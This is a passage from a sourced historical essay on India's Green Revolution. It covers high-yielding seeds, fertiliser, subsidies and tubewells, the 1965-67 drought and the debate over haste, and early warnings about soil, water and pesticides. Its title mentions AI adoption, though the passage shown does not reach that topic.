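# Famine Urgency and the Delayed Harms of the Green Revolution, with Lessons for Fast AI Adoption in Development

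## What the Green Revolution was and why its harms came late

The Green Revolution was the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice, grown with fertiliser, irrigation and pesticides, through developing countries from the mid-1960s. The name dates from *The Green Revolution*, a speech in Washington in March 1968 in which William Gaud contrasted Asia's record harvests with the "Red Revolution" of the Soviets. Gaud ran the US Agency for International Development, which was lending Asian governments money to buy fertiliser. In *Green Revolution* (2012), the agricultural economist Prabhu Pingali puts the main period at 1966 to 1985.

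Governments adopted the new seeds because they feared famine, and harvests grew quickly. India's wheat crop more than doubled in the five years after 1966-67. The larger harvests came with poisoned farm workers, damaged soils and falling water tables, but the public mostly learned of these harms ten, twenty or forty years later. The damage to soil and water is best documented in India, especially the north-western state of Punjab, and the harm from pesticides in the Philippines and Indonesia.

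### Short straw

Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall and thin-stemmed, and by weight they are roughly 30% grain and 70% straw, according to *Manipulating GA-Related Genes for Cereal Crop Improvement*. This causes little trouble on poor soil. Nitrogen fertiliser, however, makes the stem longer and the ear heavier, so the plant falls over in wind or heavy rain. This is called lodging, and it reduces both yield and quality. Lodging therefore limited the yield that farmers could get from the old varieties by adding fertiliser. In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity*, Norman Borlaug (1970) put that limit at about four and a half tonnes of wheat per hectare in Mexico, where he led the wheat breeding.

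Breeders solved this problem by shortening the plant. Borlaug obtained dwarfing genes from Orville Vogel of Washington State University (National Academy of Sciences, 2024). The genes came from Norin 10, a very short Japanese wheat. Borlaug's team began crossing it with their own disease-resistant Mexican wheats in 1954, and farmers had dwarf varieties by 1961. These could yield nine tonnes under ideal conditions.

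Plant scientists worked out only decades later why the genes did this. *Stacked mutations in wheat homologues of rice SEMI-DWARF1* (Barbora Ndreca, Alison Huttly and colleagues, 2024) describes the mechanism. In ordinary wheat, the hormone gibberellin lengthens stems by triggering the destruction of proteins that hold growth back. The Norin 10 genes produce shortened versions of these proteins that gibberellin cannot act on, so they continue to limit growth. The rice gene disables an enzyme that makes gibberellin, so the stem has less of it. Both crops then grow less straw and set more grains. About 70% of wheat varieties now carry one of the Norin 10 genes.

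Breeders in the Philippines produced the rice version, IR8, by crossing Dee-geo-woo-gen, a short variety from Taiwan, with Peta, a tall and vigorous one from Java. Craig Thorburn (2015), in *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia*, reports that IR8 yielded up to 10.13 tonnes per hectare in trials. IR8 and the dwarf wheats were the first high-yielding varieties (HYVs), which are short, stiff-strawed cereals that turn heavy fertiliser and water into grain without falling over.

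### Why the seeds came with water and chemicals

Dwarf varieties offered little on unfertilised, unwatered fields, because their advantage was that they could take heavy fertiliser without falling over. According to Borlaug, a kilogram of nitrogen produced about ten extra kilograms of grain from an old tall variety and twenty to twenty-five from a new one. That made fertiliser worth buying in amounts no Asian smallholder had used before, and India's nitrogen consumption rose from 538,000 tonnes in 1964-65 to 1.2 million five years later.

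Using more fertiliser made a reliable water supply more important. Roots take up nitrogen dissolved in soil moisture, so a farmer who bought fertiliser and then missed a rain lost that money as well as the crop. Borlaug explained that the sowing date made little difference when poor soil kept yields low. With the new seed and plenty of fertiliser, a well-run hectare could yield five tonnes of wheat in winter and seven of rice in summer, but late sowing cut the combined yield from twelve tonnes to seven. These figures were for good farmers on good land (the average Indian wheat yield in 1970-71 was 1.3 tonnes), but timing mattered on ordinary farms too. Sowing on time required water on the right day, and growing a second crop in the dry months required water when there was no rain. The dwarf wheats also had a small disadvantage in dry places, where farmers sow deep to reach moist soil, because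 their seedlings emerge poorly from that depth.

More nitrogen reliably gives more rice from HYVs, but Thorburn finds no comparable evidence that more insecticide does. Officials did have reasons to expect insect problems, because close planting, heavy fertiliser and a dense canopy of leaves all favour certain insects, as Thorburn notes. In Indonesia they responded with calendar spraying, applying insecticide on fixed dates whether or not there were pests in the field. The Indonesian word for pesticide, *obat*, also means medicine. Entomologists now widely hold that excessive spraying caused many of the insect outbreaks that followed, according to *Virulence Adaptation by Rice Planthoppers and Leafhoppers to Resistance Genes and Loci*.

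Farmers could rarely get the new seed, fertiliser and pesticides separately. In the Philippines, Gaud's agency designed a kit containing IR8 seed, fertiliser, pesticides and instructions. It paid for the first hundred kits, and farmers had bought over 22,000 by early 1968. Turkish farmers who wanted the new seed on credit had to take the fertiliser on credit as well. Indonesian farmers who bought seed on credit through the village cooperative had to accept the whole prescribed bundle, including insecticide. Farmers in such a scheme could not find out how their crop would have done without the insecticide.

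### The institutes

The wheat came from a programme that the Mexican government and the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, began in 1943, when Mexico imported more than half its wheat. The programme grew into the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center, known by its Spanish initials as CIMMYT. Borlaug said it was organised as an international centre in 1963, but economic historians usually give 1967. The rice came from a sister body, the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) at Los Baños in the Philippines, which the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations set up with the Philippine government in 1960.

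These bodies worked on a much larger scale than national programmes. India's whole rice programme was making a few dozen crosses a year around 1960, while IRRI averaged more than 2,500 in its early years (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, *Two Blades of Grass*, 2021). They also gave the results away. HYV seed had no owner and reproduced itself, so farmers sold it and passed it on to their neighbours, which largely explains how fast it spread. By 1970 farmers in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan had planted nearly 10 million hectares of HYV wheat. Because the seed spread from farmer to farmer, it could also reach people well before any advice on how to use it.

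Modern varieties spread fastest on irrigated land, so Punjab and Java led while the rain-fed districts of the same countries lagged. By 1998 the varieties covered 82% of the planted area in Asia and 27% in Africa.

### Prices, subsidies and wells

IR8 cost about four times as much to grow as ordinary rice, by Gaud's estimate. A smallholder who borrowed to grow it risked a failed crop, or a price collapse if everybody's crop succeeded. Governments took on much of the price risk. India did so through the minimum support price, at which the government undertakes to buy a crop. The Indian Economic Service's *Minimum Support Prices* describes it as a way of inducing farmers to adopt the new technology. In 1965 India created a commission to advise on these prices. According to the Commission for Agricultural Costs and Prices' *Price Policy for Kharif Crops* for the 2017-18 season, the commission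 weighs production costs, supply and demand, and prices at home and abroad in its recommendations on 23 commodities.

A support price works only where a buyer will pay it. The Food Corporation of India, a state company, buys grain on the government's behalf, but it buys a great deal in some places and very little in others. The guarantee has therefore worked mainly for wheat and rice in a few states, especially Punjab. It has also lasted, and purchases have grown. IANS's *Procurement of 6 Rabi crops surges* (2026) reports official totals showing that government purchases of six winter crops averaged about 23 million tonnes a year in the decade to 2013-14 and nearly 33 million in the next twelve years. The wheat price announced for the coming season is ₹2,610 per 100 kilograms, a little over twice the average cost of production, according to Hindustan Times' *Cabinet hikes minimum support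 prices of Rabi crops* (2026).

Input subsidies lowered farmers' costs. The state sold fertiliser, pesticides, canal water or electricity below cost, or gave them away. Indonesia's spending on pesticide subsidies rose from $50 million a year in the 1970s to more than $150 million in the mid-1980s. Several Indian states gave farmers free electricity, which they used mostly to pump water.

The pumps sat on tubewells, which are drilled wells, usually belonging to a single farmer. Canal managers decide when to release water, but a tubewell's owner can switch it on when needed, and the new seeds yielded more with that control. Borlaug estimated that Indian farmers sank 70,000 private tubewells in the 1969-70 season alone, enough to irrigate another 1.4 million hectares, or about twenty hectares a well. Neighbouring wells draw on the same aquifer (the water-bearing rock or sand below), so a farmer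 who pumps less mostly leaves more water for the neighbours.

Pingali blames the environmental damage on these policies rather than on the technology itself, because cheap inputs and protected prices gave farmers no reason to use inputs sparingly. Indonesia's experience with pesticides supports this, since insecticide use fell sharply once the subsidies ended. Policy and technology are harder to separate for water and fertiliser. The seeds were profitable only when farmers used a lot of both, so a government that wanted them planted quickly had a strong reason to make both cheap.

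| Year | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Mexico and the Rockefeller Foundation begin joint crop research | Borlaug |
| 1954 | Breeders in Mexico start crossing their wheats with Norin 10 | Borlaug |
| 1960 | The Ford and Rockefeller Foundations and the Philippine government found IRRI | Borlaug |
| 1965 | India imports 250 tonnes of dwarf wheat seed for farm trials and sets up its price commission | Borlaug; Indian Economic Service |
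| 1966 | India imports 18,000 tonnes of the seed; IRRI releases IR8 | Borlaug; Thorburn |
| 1968 | Gaud coins the name "Green Revolution" | Gaud |
| 1984 | Indonesia, once the world's largest rice importer, becomes self-sufficient | Thorburn |
| 1986 | After insects destroy some 275,000 hectares of rice in two seasons, Indonesia bans 57 pesticide formulations | Thorburn |
| 1998 | Modern varieties cover 82% of the planted area in Asia | Pingali |
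| 2026 | India raises the wheat support price again, to ₹2,610 per 100 kilograms | Hindustan Times |

### Why the harms came late

A deferred harm is damage that occurs or becomes visible years after the choice that caused it. An accumulating harm grows as a stock runs down or builds up, such as when an aquifer empties or evaporating irrigation water leaves salt in a field. A harm is often both, but a single heavy exposure to a poison can make someone ill years later without anything building up in the meantime.

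A large stock of a resource delays the harm from overusing it. Suppose that rain and seepage return 100 units of water a year to an aquifer and that farmers pump 150. The aquifer loses 50 units a year, so if it holds 2,000 it will last forty years. In year thirty the wheat looks as good as it did in year one, but the pumps are lifting water from further down. National accounts include the extra grain every season but omit the lost water. Punjab has been depleting its groundwater in this way. Down To Earth's *'Green Revolution' was coined 57 years ago this month* (2025) cites official estimates that around 80% of the state's groundwater units are over-exploited, meaning that farmers and other users take out more water each year than is replenished.

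Pesticide illness can also take years to recognise. A disease may develop slowly, and a farm worker with a headache and nausea after spraying may never see a doctor, or may see one who does not ask about the spray. Indonesia was already spraying its rice land from aircraft in the late 1960s, but the health studies showing how vulnerable rice farmers were to poisoning came from a pest-management programme that began in 1989.

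People saw some of the harm as it happened, but the figures that reached decision-makers left it out. Within Indonesia's agriculture ministry, officials lowered estimates of insect damage at every step from sub-district to capital, because a bad outbreak embarrassed the official one level up.

These delays call for different kinds of monitoring. Measuring the water level in the same well every year can show that an aquifer is emptying decades before it fails. A slow disease gives no such warning, so doctors can at best keep track of the people exposed. Where officials understate the figures, more reports through the same channel don't help, and someone outside it has to check. Even early signs would not have been enough on their own. Small patches of rice killed by the brown planthopper, the insect behind Indonesia's losses of 1985-86, appeared on IRRI's own farm in 1964, two years before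 the institute released IR8. The patches were visible, but a few of them on a test plot gave little reason to expect a plague.

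## Famine fears and the decision to adopt quickly, 1943 to 1967

India's leaders of the 1960s had all lived through the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed about 3.5 million people. *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* (Siegel, 2018) describes how the famine developed. Japan's conquest of Burma cut the province's imports by only about 15%, but frightened landlords and traders held back grain. British officials, fearing an invasion, confiscated boats that carried rice along the coast. A cyclone then washed away the winter crop around Midnapore. The economist Amartya Sen later used the case to argue that famines result less from an overall lack of food than from people losing the means to get it.

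Jawaharlal Nehru, who became India's first prime minister in 1947, called the famine "the final judgment on British rule in India". Nationalists of every party had argued that only a free government could be trusted to feed the country, so a famine after independence would have been a failure by their own standard.

By the late 1950s foreign advisers had begun to describe the danger as a race between population growth and food production. In 1959 the Ford Foundation sent thirteen American agricultural experts to India at the Indian government's request. Time magazine reported their calculation that by 1966 India would have 80 million more people and an annual grain shortfall of 28 million tonnes, about a quarter of what it needed. They warned that millions might starve in a crisis that "no conceivable program of imports or rationing can meet". The government responded with a pilot scheme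 in thirteen districts, which had mixed results.

Meanwhile India covered its shortfalls with American wheat under Public Law 480, a US law that sent surplus grain abroad on easy terms, with part of the payment in rupees. *Ideas, Interests and Institutions in Policy Change* (Varshney, 1988) reports that shipments rose from 3.1 million tonnes in 1956 to 10 million in 1966. Even at their peak they equalled no more than 15% of India's own output, but the public system that supplied the cities depended on them almost completely. According to The Globalist, an Indian official told a reporter who asked about the country's grain stocks that they were in the grain elevators of Kansas.

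### Wheat by the month

India's monsoon failed in 1965 and again in 1966. The grain harvest fell from a record 89 million tonnes to about 72 million, and the next was barely better. Frankel (1969), in *India's New Strategy of Agricultural Development*, reports that by 1966 the government had put some 30 million city people on full rations and another 200 million, over a third of the population, on partial rations. Grain prices had already climbed 56% in five years, and they rose another 44% in 1967.

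American wheat reserves were shrinking too, from 38.4 million tonnes in 1961 to 22.2 million in 1965. That autumn President Lyndon Johnson took personal charge of the shipments and began releasing them a month at a time, a policy he called the "short tether". In return he wanted higher prices for Indian farmers, private fertiliser factories and more irrigation. The US embassy in Delhi had asked for a fifteen-month agreement instead. It warned in a cable, the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the White House*, that holding up food during India's war with Pakistan would give the Soviets more influence.

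By the spring of 1966, the State and Agriculture Departments were telling Johnson that India had made the farm reforms and that a second crop failure might bring famine. He kept food aid on a short tether for another year. In November 1966, India's food minister said that stocks would run out by mid-January unless two million tonnes came at once. That month Johnson complained to his agriculture secretary about what America got in return for its food: "Usually we just get kicked in the pants." According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on his recorded calls, he was complaining about foreign policy, particularly Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's criticism of the United States. India Before 91 (1966) records that Johnson released 900,000 tonnes in December. Robert Paarlberg, a political scientist whose research Varshney follows, inferred that Johnson continued the policy after the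 farm reforms because of India's stand on the Vietnam War. The recording is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. According to ThePrint, Gandhi told her press adviser after one call to Johnson that she never wanted India to have to beg for food again.

The drought was worst in and around Bihar, a poor state in the east. A normal grain harvest there was 7.4 million tonnes, and the 1966-67 harvest was 3.6 million, according to *Public Discourse and India's Green Revolution* (Joshi, 2021), a student thesis that uses the state government's famine report. In the spring of 1967 the state declared famine or scarcity in one district after another, and about 13.4 million people lived in the famine zones.

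The best-known famine predictions were in two books, *Famine 1975!* (1967) by William and Paul Paddock and *The Population Bomb* (1968) by Paul Ehrlich. The Paddocks applied military triage to hungry countries and put India among those beyond saving. They wrote that American resources would not be enough "to keep famine out of India during the 1970s". Neither book can have influenced India's decision, which the government had made by the end of 1966.

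### What Subramaniam proposed

Nehru died in May 1964. His successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, moved C. Subramaniam from the steel ministry to food and agriculture. Subramaniam approached farming as he had approached steel, reasoning that no factory grows while it loses money and that Indian agriculture was "a losing concern for the farmer". His first cabinet paper was therefore about prices. On 1 August Shastri appointed a committee under his chief official, L. K. Jha. On 24 September it recommended prices that would encourage farmers to invest in new methods. The price commission and the Food Corporation were in place by January 1965. The government took these steps in a year of record harvest, before the rains failed.

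The second part of the plan was the technology, which the ministry outlined in August 1965. It proposed to put the new seed, fertiliser and pesticides into "a few areas with assured rainfall and irrigation". Subramaniam defended the plan on 7 December in the Lok Sabha (1965), the lower house of parliament, after 75 members had spoken. He wanted 32.5 million acres (about 13 million hectares) under the new varieties by 1971, when the next five-year plan was due to end. That was a tenth of the sown area and half of the land with reliable water. He said this would yield at least 25 million extra tonnes and make India self-sufficient.

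He wanted to concentrate the inputs because, he told the house, using them together gave two or three times the sum of the gains from each alone. He drew this lesson from the thirteen-district pilot, although he conceded in the same speech that the pilot had not raised output as much as the government had expected.

Johnson and the World Bank both later took credit for the new policy, but the dates Varshney gives cast doubt on their claims. The Bank's mission to India reported in October 1965, nine months after the price bodies were set up. Johnson's demands reached Delhi that same autumn, after the ministry had published its outline. Indian agriculture ministers had been asking for better prices and new technology since 1956, but Nehru had blocked them. Outsiders mattered more as a source of money. The Rockefeller Foundation supplied the foreign currency for the large seed order, and the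 US and the Bank helped to pay for fertiliser. The one thing they forced on India against the wishes of its own ministries was the 36.5% devaluation of the rupee in June 1966. American pressure could also work against its stated aim. Subramaniam complained in December 1965 that Washington was telling India to use more fertiliser while withholding the aid that India had set aside to buy it.

### Who objected, and what they wanted instead

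The finance minister, T. T. Krishnamachari, was the first to object. He expected higher food prices to hurt factory workers and the urban poor and to cause unrest. This account of the cabinet dispute comes from his opponent, Subramaniam, but the worry was standard for a finance ministry, since food weighed heavily in the price index and in wages.

The Planning Commission, which drew up the five-year plans, objected to the cost. The ministry wanted 1,114 crore rupees of foreign currency over five years (a crore is ten million), nearly six times the figure for agriculture in the previous plan. The planners already expected a gap of 1,550 crore between export earnings and the country's needs. They proposed cutting the ministry's programme by 46% and its fertiliser by 58%.

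They wanted to return instead to Nehru's approach of community development, elected village councils and co-operatives. Nehru had also wanted land reform, and had called reliance on fertiliser "a dangerous tendency" that turned farmers away from manure. His approach cost little foreign currency and tried to change who held land and power in the villages, but its record was poor. Landlords had joined the ruling Congress party, sat in state legislatures and written loopholes into the land laws. Subramaniam responded in 1965 by asking, "shall we wait indefinitely for the cooperatives to become effective instruments?" Members on the left of Congress replied that he was giving up equality for output. The party's January 1965 session passed a compromise resolution that endorsed both.

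Organic manure also had advocates in parliament, and Subramaniam replied that the new varieties needed 80 to 120 pounds of nitrogen an acre. The best compost was about 1% nitrogen, so supplying 100 pounds would take 10,000 pounds of compost, or about four and a half tonnes, for every acre and every crop. No village had that much. The plants also needed later doses of nitrogen, and nobody could spread tonnes of compost on a standing crop. His argument is sound for fields that need 100 pounds an acre.

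A third proposal accepted chemical fertiliser but disputed the dose. Each extra pound of nitrogen on a field adds less grain than the one before, so a country with too little fertiliser gets more grain by spreading it thinly over more land. V. G. Panse made this case at a fertiliser seminar in 1965, and the economists B. S. Minhas and T. N. Srinivasan made it in a planning journal in January 1966. The ministry recommended 80 pounds an acre for wheat and rice, and Frankel reports that its critics proposed 50 or 60. Subramaniam's claim about multiplying inputs addressed their argument, unlike his point about compost, but the claim rested on a pilot with mixed results.

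Members from dry areas raised a plainer objection. Bhagwat Jha Azad, from Bhagalpur in Bihar, said that the country needed irrigation more than fertiliser, and that the plan would help districts with a surplus and leave the others short. When the minister listed the drought-stricken states, A. P. Sharma, also from Bihar, interrupted to add Bihar. The state declared famine sixteen months later. State governments liked higher farm spending and supported Subramaniam against the planners, but when Delhi asked them to favour the irrigated districts, village leaders elsewhere protested and the states spread fertiliser and seed as widely as they could.

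Political events ended the dispute before there was enough evidence to settle it. At the end of December 1965 an old allegation resurfaced that Krishnamachari had done favours for his sons' firm, and he resigned when Shastri ordered an inquiry. Varshney interprets this as Shastri's way of ending the policy dispute, but admits it is unclear how the case came to matter just then. The new finance minister released the foreign currency for fertiliser. Shastri died in January 1966, and his successor, Indira Gandhi, gave Subramaniam a seat on the Planning Commission. The Commission had called for a return to co-operatives in September 1965, but by August 1966 its draft plan endorsed high-yielding seed with heavy fertiliser on irrigated land.

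### What haste changed

| Decision | Evidence beforehand | End date | Measure of success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed prices, 1964-65 | A committee report after eight weeks | None | Grain output, weighed against living costs and wages | Varshney |
| Mexican wheat, 1965-66 | Four years at research stations, then one season on farms | None | Yield and area planted | Varshney |
| Taiwanese rice, 1966 | Reported yields in Taiwan | None | Yield and area planted | Frankel |
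| Concentration on irrigated land, 1965-66 | A thirteen-district pilot with mixed results | None | 25 million extra tonnes by 1971 | Lok Sabha |
| Fertiliser and pesticide imports, 1965-66 | Results from the pilot and from other countries | "Interim", until Indian factories caught up | Tonnes of nitrogen supplied | Lok Sabha |

The farm trials of wheat were in effect demonstrations. For the 1965-66 season the ministry imported about 200 tonnes of Mexican seed (250 by Borlaug's count) and chose a thousand well-irrigated plots. Each farmer planted two hectares with the full set of inputs and kept the rest of the land in the old crops, and the government promised to cover any loss. Subramaniam recalled farmers coming "as on a pilgrimage" to see the results. The ministry had planned to import 5,000 tonnes for the next season but bought 18,000. Farmers sowed about 1.9 million hectares of new varieties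 in 1966-67 and 15.4 million four years later.

These plots fairly tested whether the wheat would yield well on good land with plenty of water, and it did. They could not show how it would do on poor land, or how growing it for ten years would affect the soil. Subramaniam had designed the one-season trial before the drought began, so famine did not shorten it. The emergency affected the next step, when India relied on a single harvest to buy more than three times as much seed as planned.

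The rice decision shows the harm of haste more clearly. Officials in Delhi picked three varieties because they had done well in Taiwan. In March 1966 representatives of Madras and Andhra Pradesh told the officials that these varieties were unsuitable for the main season because they ripened just as the October monsoon arrived. Reports of bacterial blight came that summer, after the ministry had made the same varieties the mainstay of its rice programme. Subramaniam's personal secretary told Frankel that the programme was to some extent "an act of faith". One more season of trials in the southern states would probably have exposed both faults, though not a falling water table.

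The burden of proof also shifted towards critics of the package. Its supporters had to show high yields on good land, which took one season, while anyone proposing an alternative had to show that it would feed the country by 1971. Subramaniam told parliament that the choice was between importing fertiliser and starving millions of people, and promised that food would rank equally with defence for foreign currency. This made smaller doses of fertiliser or slower expansion sound like accepting deaths, though Panse and his allies claimed that their method would produce more grain from the same amount of fertiliser.

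Subramaniam acknowledged some of the risks in his speech. He told the house that heavily fertilised new varieties were more susceptible to pests and diseases, and gave this as the reason for buying pesticides. He also said that irrigation had brought three million acres of Punjab into use while waterlogging had taken another three million out. To fix the waterlogging, he proposed intensive use of tubewells, which would lower the water table and supply water for a second crop. Pumping was thus official policy in Punjab partly because the water table was too high, and the plan set no depth at which pumping should stop.

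The price support also had no stopping point. Subramaniam expected higher output to bring food prices down eventually, but in their 1966 draft the planners wrote only of keeping the price situation "under constant review". Success was measured in tonnes, and one of the scientists' recruiting letters invited wheat growers to join the National Tonnage Club of Farmers, with Subramaniam as its president, to promote "the rapid exploitation" of research results.

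### Was mass famine near?

Frontline's *1966* gives the usual account, in which the new wheat rescued India from impending mass famine and dependence on foreign aid. The evidence for the danger is substantial. Farmers had almost no new land left to plough, the population was growing by 2.3% a year, and two harvests in a row had failed. The cities were eating American wheat, which President Johnson released month by month while US reserves shrank. India also asked Canada, Australia, France, the Soviet Union, Mexico and Argentina for grain, but could not get enough cheap grain from them to replace the American wheat. Any government that remembered the Bengal famine had good reason to act. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Borlaug argued that it was far better to struggle with "new problems caused by abundance" than with famine. Scientific American's *Farm Protests in India Are Writing the Green Revolution's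 Obituary* quotes this passage in order to reject it.

Historians have challenged nearly every part of this account since Nick Cullather's *The Hungry World* (2010). The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone drew their work together in a 2019 paper in *The Geographical Journal* and in an accompanying essay, which the campaign group GMWatch reposted as *Historians rethink the Green Revolution* (2019). Stone argues that India imported wheat because of its policies, and that overpopulation had little to do with it. In his account, Nehru put heavy industry first and took free American grain to keep food cheap for factory workers, which undercut Indian farmers. In *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint* (The India Forum, 2023), Stone adds that the government encouraged farmers to move millions of acres from rice to jute for export.

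Stone also doubts that there was a famine. Indian officials called it a sham, reporters looked for starving peasants and found none, and later analysts found little evidence of extra deaths. Since a rare two-year drought killed few people before the new seeds had spread, he doubts that many would have starved once the rains returned. He estimates that Borlaug saved "like zero" lives, compared with the billion that admirers credit him with saving.

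The Ford Foundation team's forecast gives some support to the sceptics. Its figures imply a need of about 110 million tonnes in 1966. India harvested 72 million and imported roughly ten, so the gap was about as large as the team had feared. The team had said that rationing and imports could not meet such a crisis, but they did. People ate less and paid more, but millions did not die. The forecast's "needs" were a planning target, well above the level at which people starve.

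Stone's argument from the low death toll is weaker. Roy (2016), in *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'?*, also finds that few people starved in 1966, but calls the conditions "famine-like". Roy explains the decline of Indian famines since 1900 by better information, greater capacity for relief and cheaper transport. If relief prevented deaths, a low toll does not show that the danger was imaginary. The official denials are also poor evidence, because the central government had reasons to play the crisis down. It distrusted reports from Bihar, which had its own reasons to exaggerate, since state governments had used famine declarations to win federal money and to avoid handing over grain. Joshi, working partly from photographs and a contemporary study of the relief effort, describes emaciated crowds at the food centres in Patna, and calls the available death figures inconsistent and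 inconclusive.

Relief worked in 1966-67 with very little help from the new seeds, which covered under 2% of the cropped area that year. American wheat and ration cards fed the cities, so dwarf wheat did not save India from famine in those years. There is a better case that it protected India in later droughts. Varshney points out that public grain stocks reached 30 million tonnes by 1986-87 and that the severe drought of the following year brought no famine. How much the seeds contributed to this depends partly on how much grain India would have grown without them. Varshney puts output growth at 2.7% a year both before and after the mid-1960s, which weakens the case for the seeds.

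Two writers give Bihar a larger role. Khan's (2019) legal history chapter, *The 'Bihar Famine' and the Authorisation of the Green Revolution in India*, treats imagined disaster, along with the promise of development, as a source of authority for programmes of this kind. Joshi goes further and argues that public protest over the famine created the crisis atmosphere that produced the new policy. But Bihar declared famine in the spring of 1967, when the price bodies were two years old and the 18,000 tonnes of wheat seed had already arrived. The famine could not have caused the programme, though it could justify it and protect it from critics, which is closer to Khan's point.

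### What each view implies for haste

If the standard account is right, India could not prudently have waited. American grain had saved it once, but President Johnson changed the terms with his mood, and the reserves in Kansas might have been empty if the monsoon had failed a third time. That justifies buying seed and fertiliser quickly, even if haste led to mistakes like the Taiwanese rice. It does not by itself justify using 80 pounds of nitrogen an acre instead of 50, since critics of the larger dose also promised more grain.

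If Stone is right, policy caused much of the emergency and could have eased it. Paying farmers more and importing grain for a few more years would have allowed time for longer trials and for irrigation in places like Bihar. Even so, India's wish to escape Johnson's short tether was reasonable, and a slower programme would have meant more years of asking him for wheat.

The emergency did not require open-ended support on either view. Setting a date for reviewing the wheat price, or a water level at which Punjab's farmers should stop adding wells, would not have delayed any seed shipments. The best time to set such limits came in 1967, when the rains returned and the harvest reached 95 million tonnes. By that November, American officials were worrying about too much wheat, and Rostow's *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* reports that some of them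 wanted to announce the next offer to India at once to raise prices for American farmers. Within weeks, M. S. Swaminathan, one of the scientists behind India's wheat programme, publicly warned that careless intensive farming would damage the soil.

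## Early warnings and what was done with them, 1968 to 1973

Swaminathan gave his warning in January 1968 at Varanasi, where he presided over the agricultural section of the Indian Science Congress. He had himself argued for bringing in dwarf wheat from Mexico. In a draft from the same crop year, he praised the speed of the change, which he thought had no parallel in the world. Indian farmers had gone from nearly 400,000 hectares of dwarf wheat the previous winter to nearly two million.

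When farmers were growing only their third crop of the new wheat, Swaminathan warned in one paragraph of worn-out soil, pesticide damage and exhausted groundwater. Frontline nevertheless reported that "nobody anticipated" that intensive planting would deplete India's soil fertility and groundwater and leave pesticide in its soils.

Swaminathan later reprinted the paragraph, and his versions differ slightly. In *Towards an Ever-Green Revolution* (1995), he began it by granting that what he called exploitive agriculture offered "great possibilities" if farmers practised it scientifically. In *Science and Our Agricultural Future*, he left that clause out but kept two historical examples of crop disease. Both versions contain the same five predictions.

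| Practice | Harm he predicted | Main response in India by 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive cropping without care for soil fertility and structure | Deserts, "ultimately" | Long-term fertiliser trials, from 1970 |
| Irrigation without drainage | Alkaline or salty soil | A soil salinity research institute at Karnal, 1969 |
| Indiscriminate use of pesticides, fungicides and weedkillers | Upset biological balance; cancer and other diseases from residues in food | The Insecticides Act, passed in 1968 and in force from 1971 |
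| Unscientific pumping of groundwater | Rapid exhaustion of a "capital resource" | A model law for licensing wells, sent to the states in 1970 |
| One or two varieties replacing many local ones over large areas | Disease that wipes out whole crops | New wheat varieties with different disease resistance |

Each prediction concerned a way of using the technology. Swaminathan objected to irrigation without drainage, for example, but did not ask farmers to stop irrigating. He went further in the last sentence of the paragraph, warning that starting this kind of farming without understanding each change, and without first building "a proper scientific and training base", might lead to an era of agricultural disaster. Taken literally, India had already broken that condition, with nearly two million hectares planted.

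### Whether the science had to come first

Borlaug took the opposite position in his Nobel lecture almost three years later, though he did not mention the address. He estimated that a country with no trained scientists needs eighteen to twenty-five years to train enough of them. He thought hungry countries could not wait that long and saw the international institutes as a faster route. He also estimated that importing seed in bulk, instead of multiplying it at home, had brought the benefits forward by three to five years.

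By his figures, a country that started from nothing in 1968 and trained its scientists first would have had enough of them only around 1990. But India already had a base for raising yields. Borlaug ranked its wheat agronomy with the best in the world, and Swaminathan credited Punjab's success partly to the support farmers got from Punjab Agricultural University. India still had to teach farmers and officials how to manage drainage, pumping and spraying, but that was a smaller job than creating a scientific profession, and India could have done it while the seed spread.

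Borlaug called the new farming "a temporary success" that had given humanity "a breathing space", and thought it could provide enough food for three decades if governments carried it through. Hariharan and Kesavan (2015), two of Swaminathan's later colleagues, write in *Birth and growth of M.S. Swaminathan Research Foundation, Chennai* that he too wanted only a breathing space before farming turned to gentler methods.

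Borlaug wanted governments to use the time the Green Revolution had bought to slow population growth. He also hoped that research would one day let cereals get nitrogen from bacteria on their roots, so that farmers would need less fertiliser. His lecture contains no plan for using less water. He counted new tubewells as pure gain and noted that India had developed less than half of its irrigation potential. In Rice Today's *Bitter harvest from a noble cause*, a defender of the programme recalls being told in the early 2000s that the bought time was also meant for learning to farm without destroying the environment. Some of the founders may have hoped for this, but the recollection dates from thirty years later, when the damage was well known.

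### Borlaug's defence of farm chemicals

Borlaug gave his fullest answer to environmental critics in *Mankind and Civilization at Another Crossroad* (Borlaug, 1971). He told the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in November 1971 that if "hysterical environmentalists" got farm chemicals banned, the world would be doomed by starvation, not poison. The environmental movement had grown out of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, which Borlaug called half science and half fiction. The dispute shows that the programme's leaders knew of the warnings about pesticides, whether or not they believed them.

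The first of his four main arguments was that natural enemies do not protect crops well enough. He had seen cotton grown without insecticide in Mexico and West Pakistan, where its worst pests and the insects that eat them are native, and the results were disastrous. He expected conventional insecticides to remain necessary for 80 to 90% of insect problems. He thought alternatives such as resistant varieties and sterilised male insects deserved more research but were far from replacing insecticides.

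He also argued that high yields spare land. At 1938-40 yields, American farmers would have needed more than twice as much land to grow their 1968-70 harvests. He said poor countries needed fertiliser because centuries of cropping had exhausted their soils and organic material could meet little of the need. Finally, he cited malaria in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), which had more than two million cases a year before it began spraying houses with DDT, and 17 in 1963. It then stopped spraying to save money, and some two million people fell ill before the programme resumed.

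The argument about land is strong, and Swaminathan made it too. In 1995 he estimated that India would have needed another 70 million hectares to grow its wheat and rice at the old yields. The malaria figures show the harm that a ban on DDT in houses could do, but they don't support spraying rice fields on fixed dates. The cotton cases are relevant to farming, but they are weaker evidence about rice, where entomologists now blame excessive spraying for many pest outbreaks. Borlaug was mostly arguing against a ban, which Swaminathan had not proposed, and Swaminathan's complaint about indiscriminate use went unanswered.

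### Warnings about land and violence

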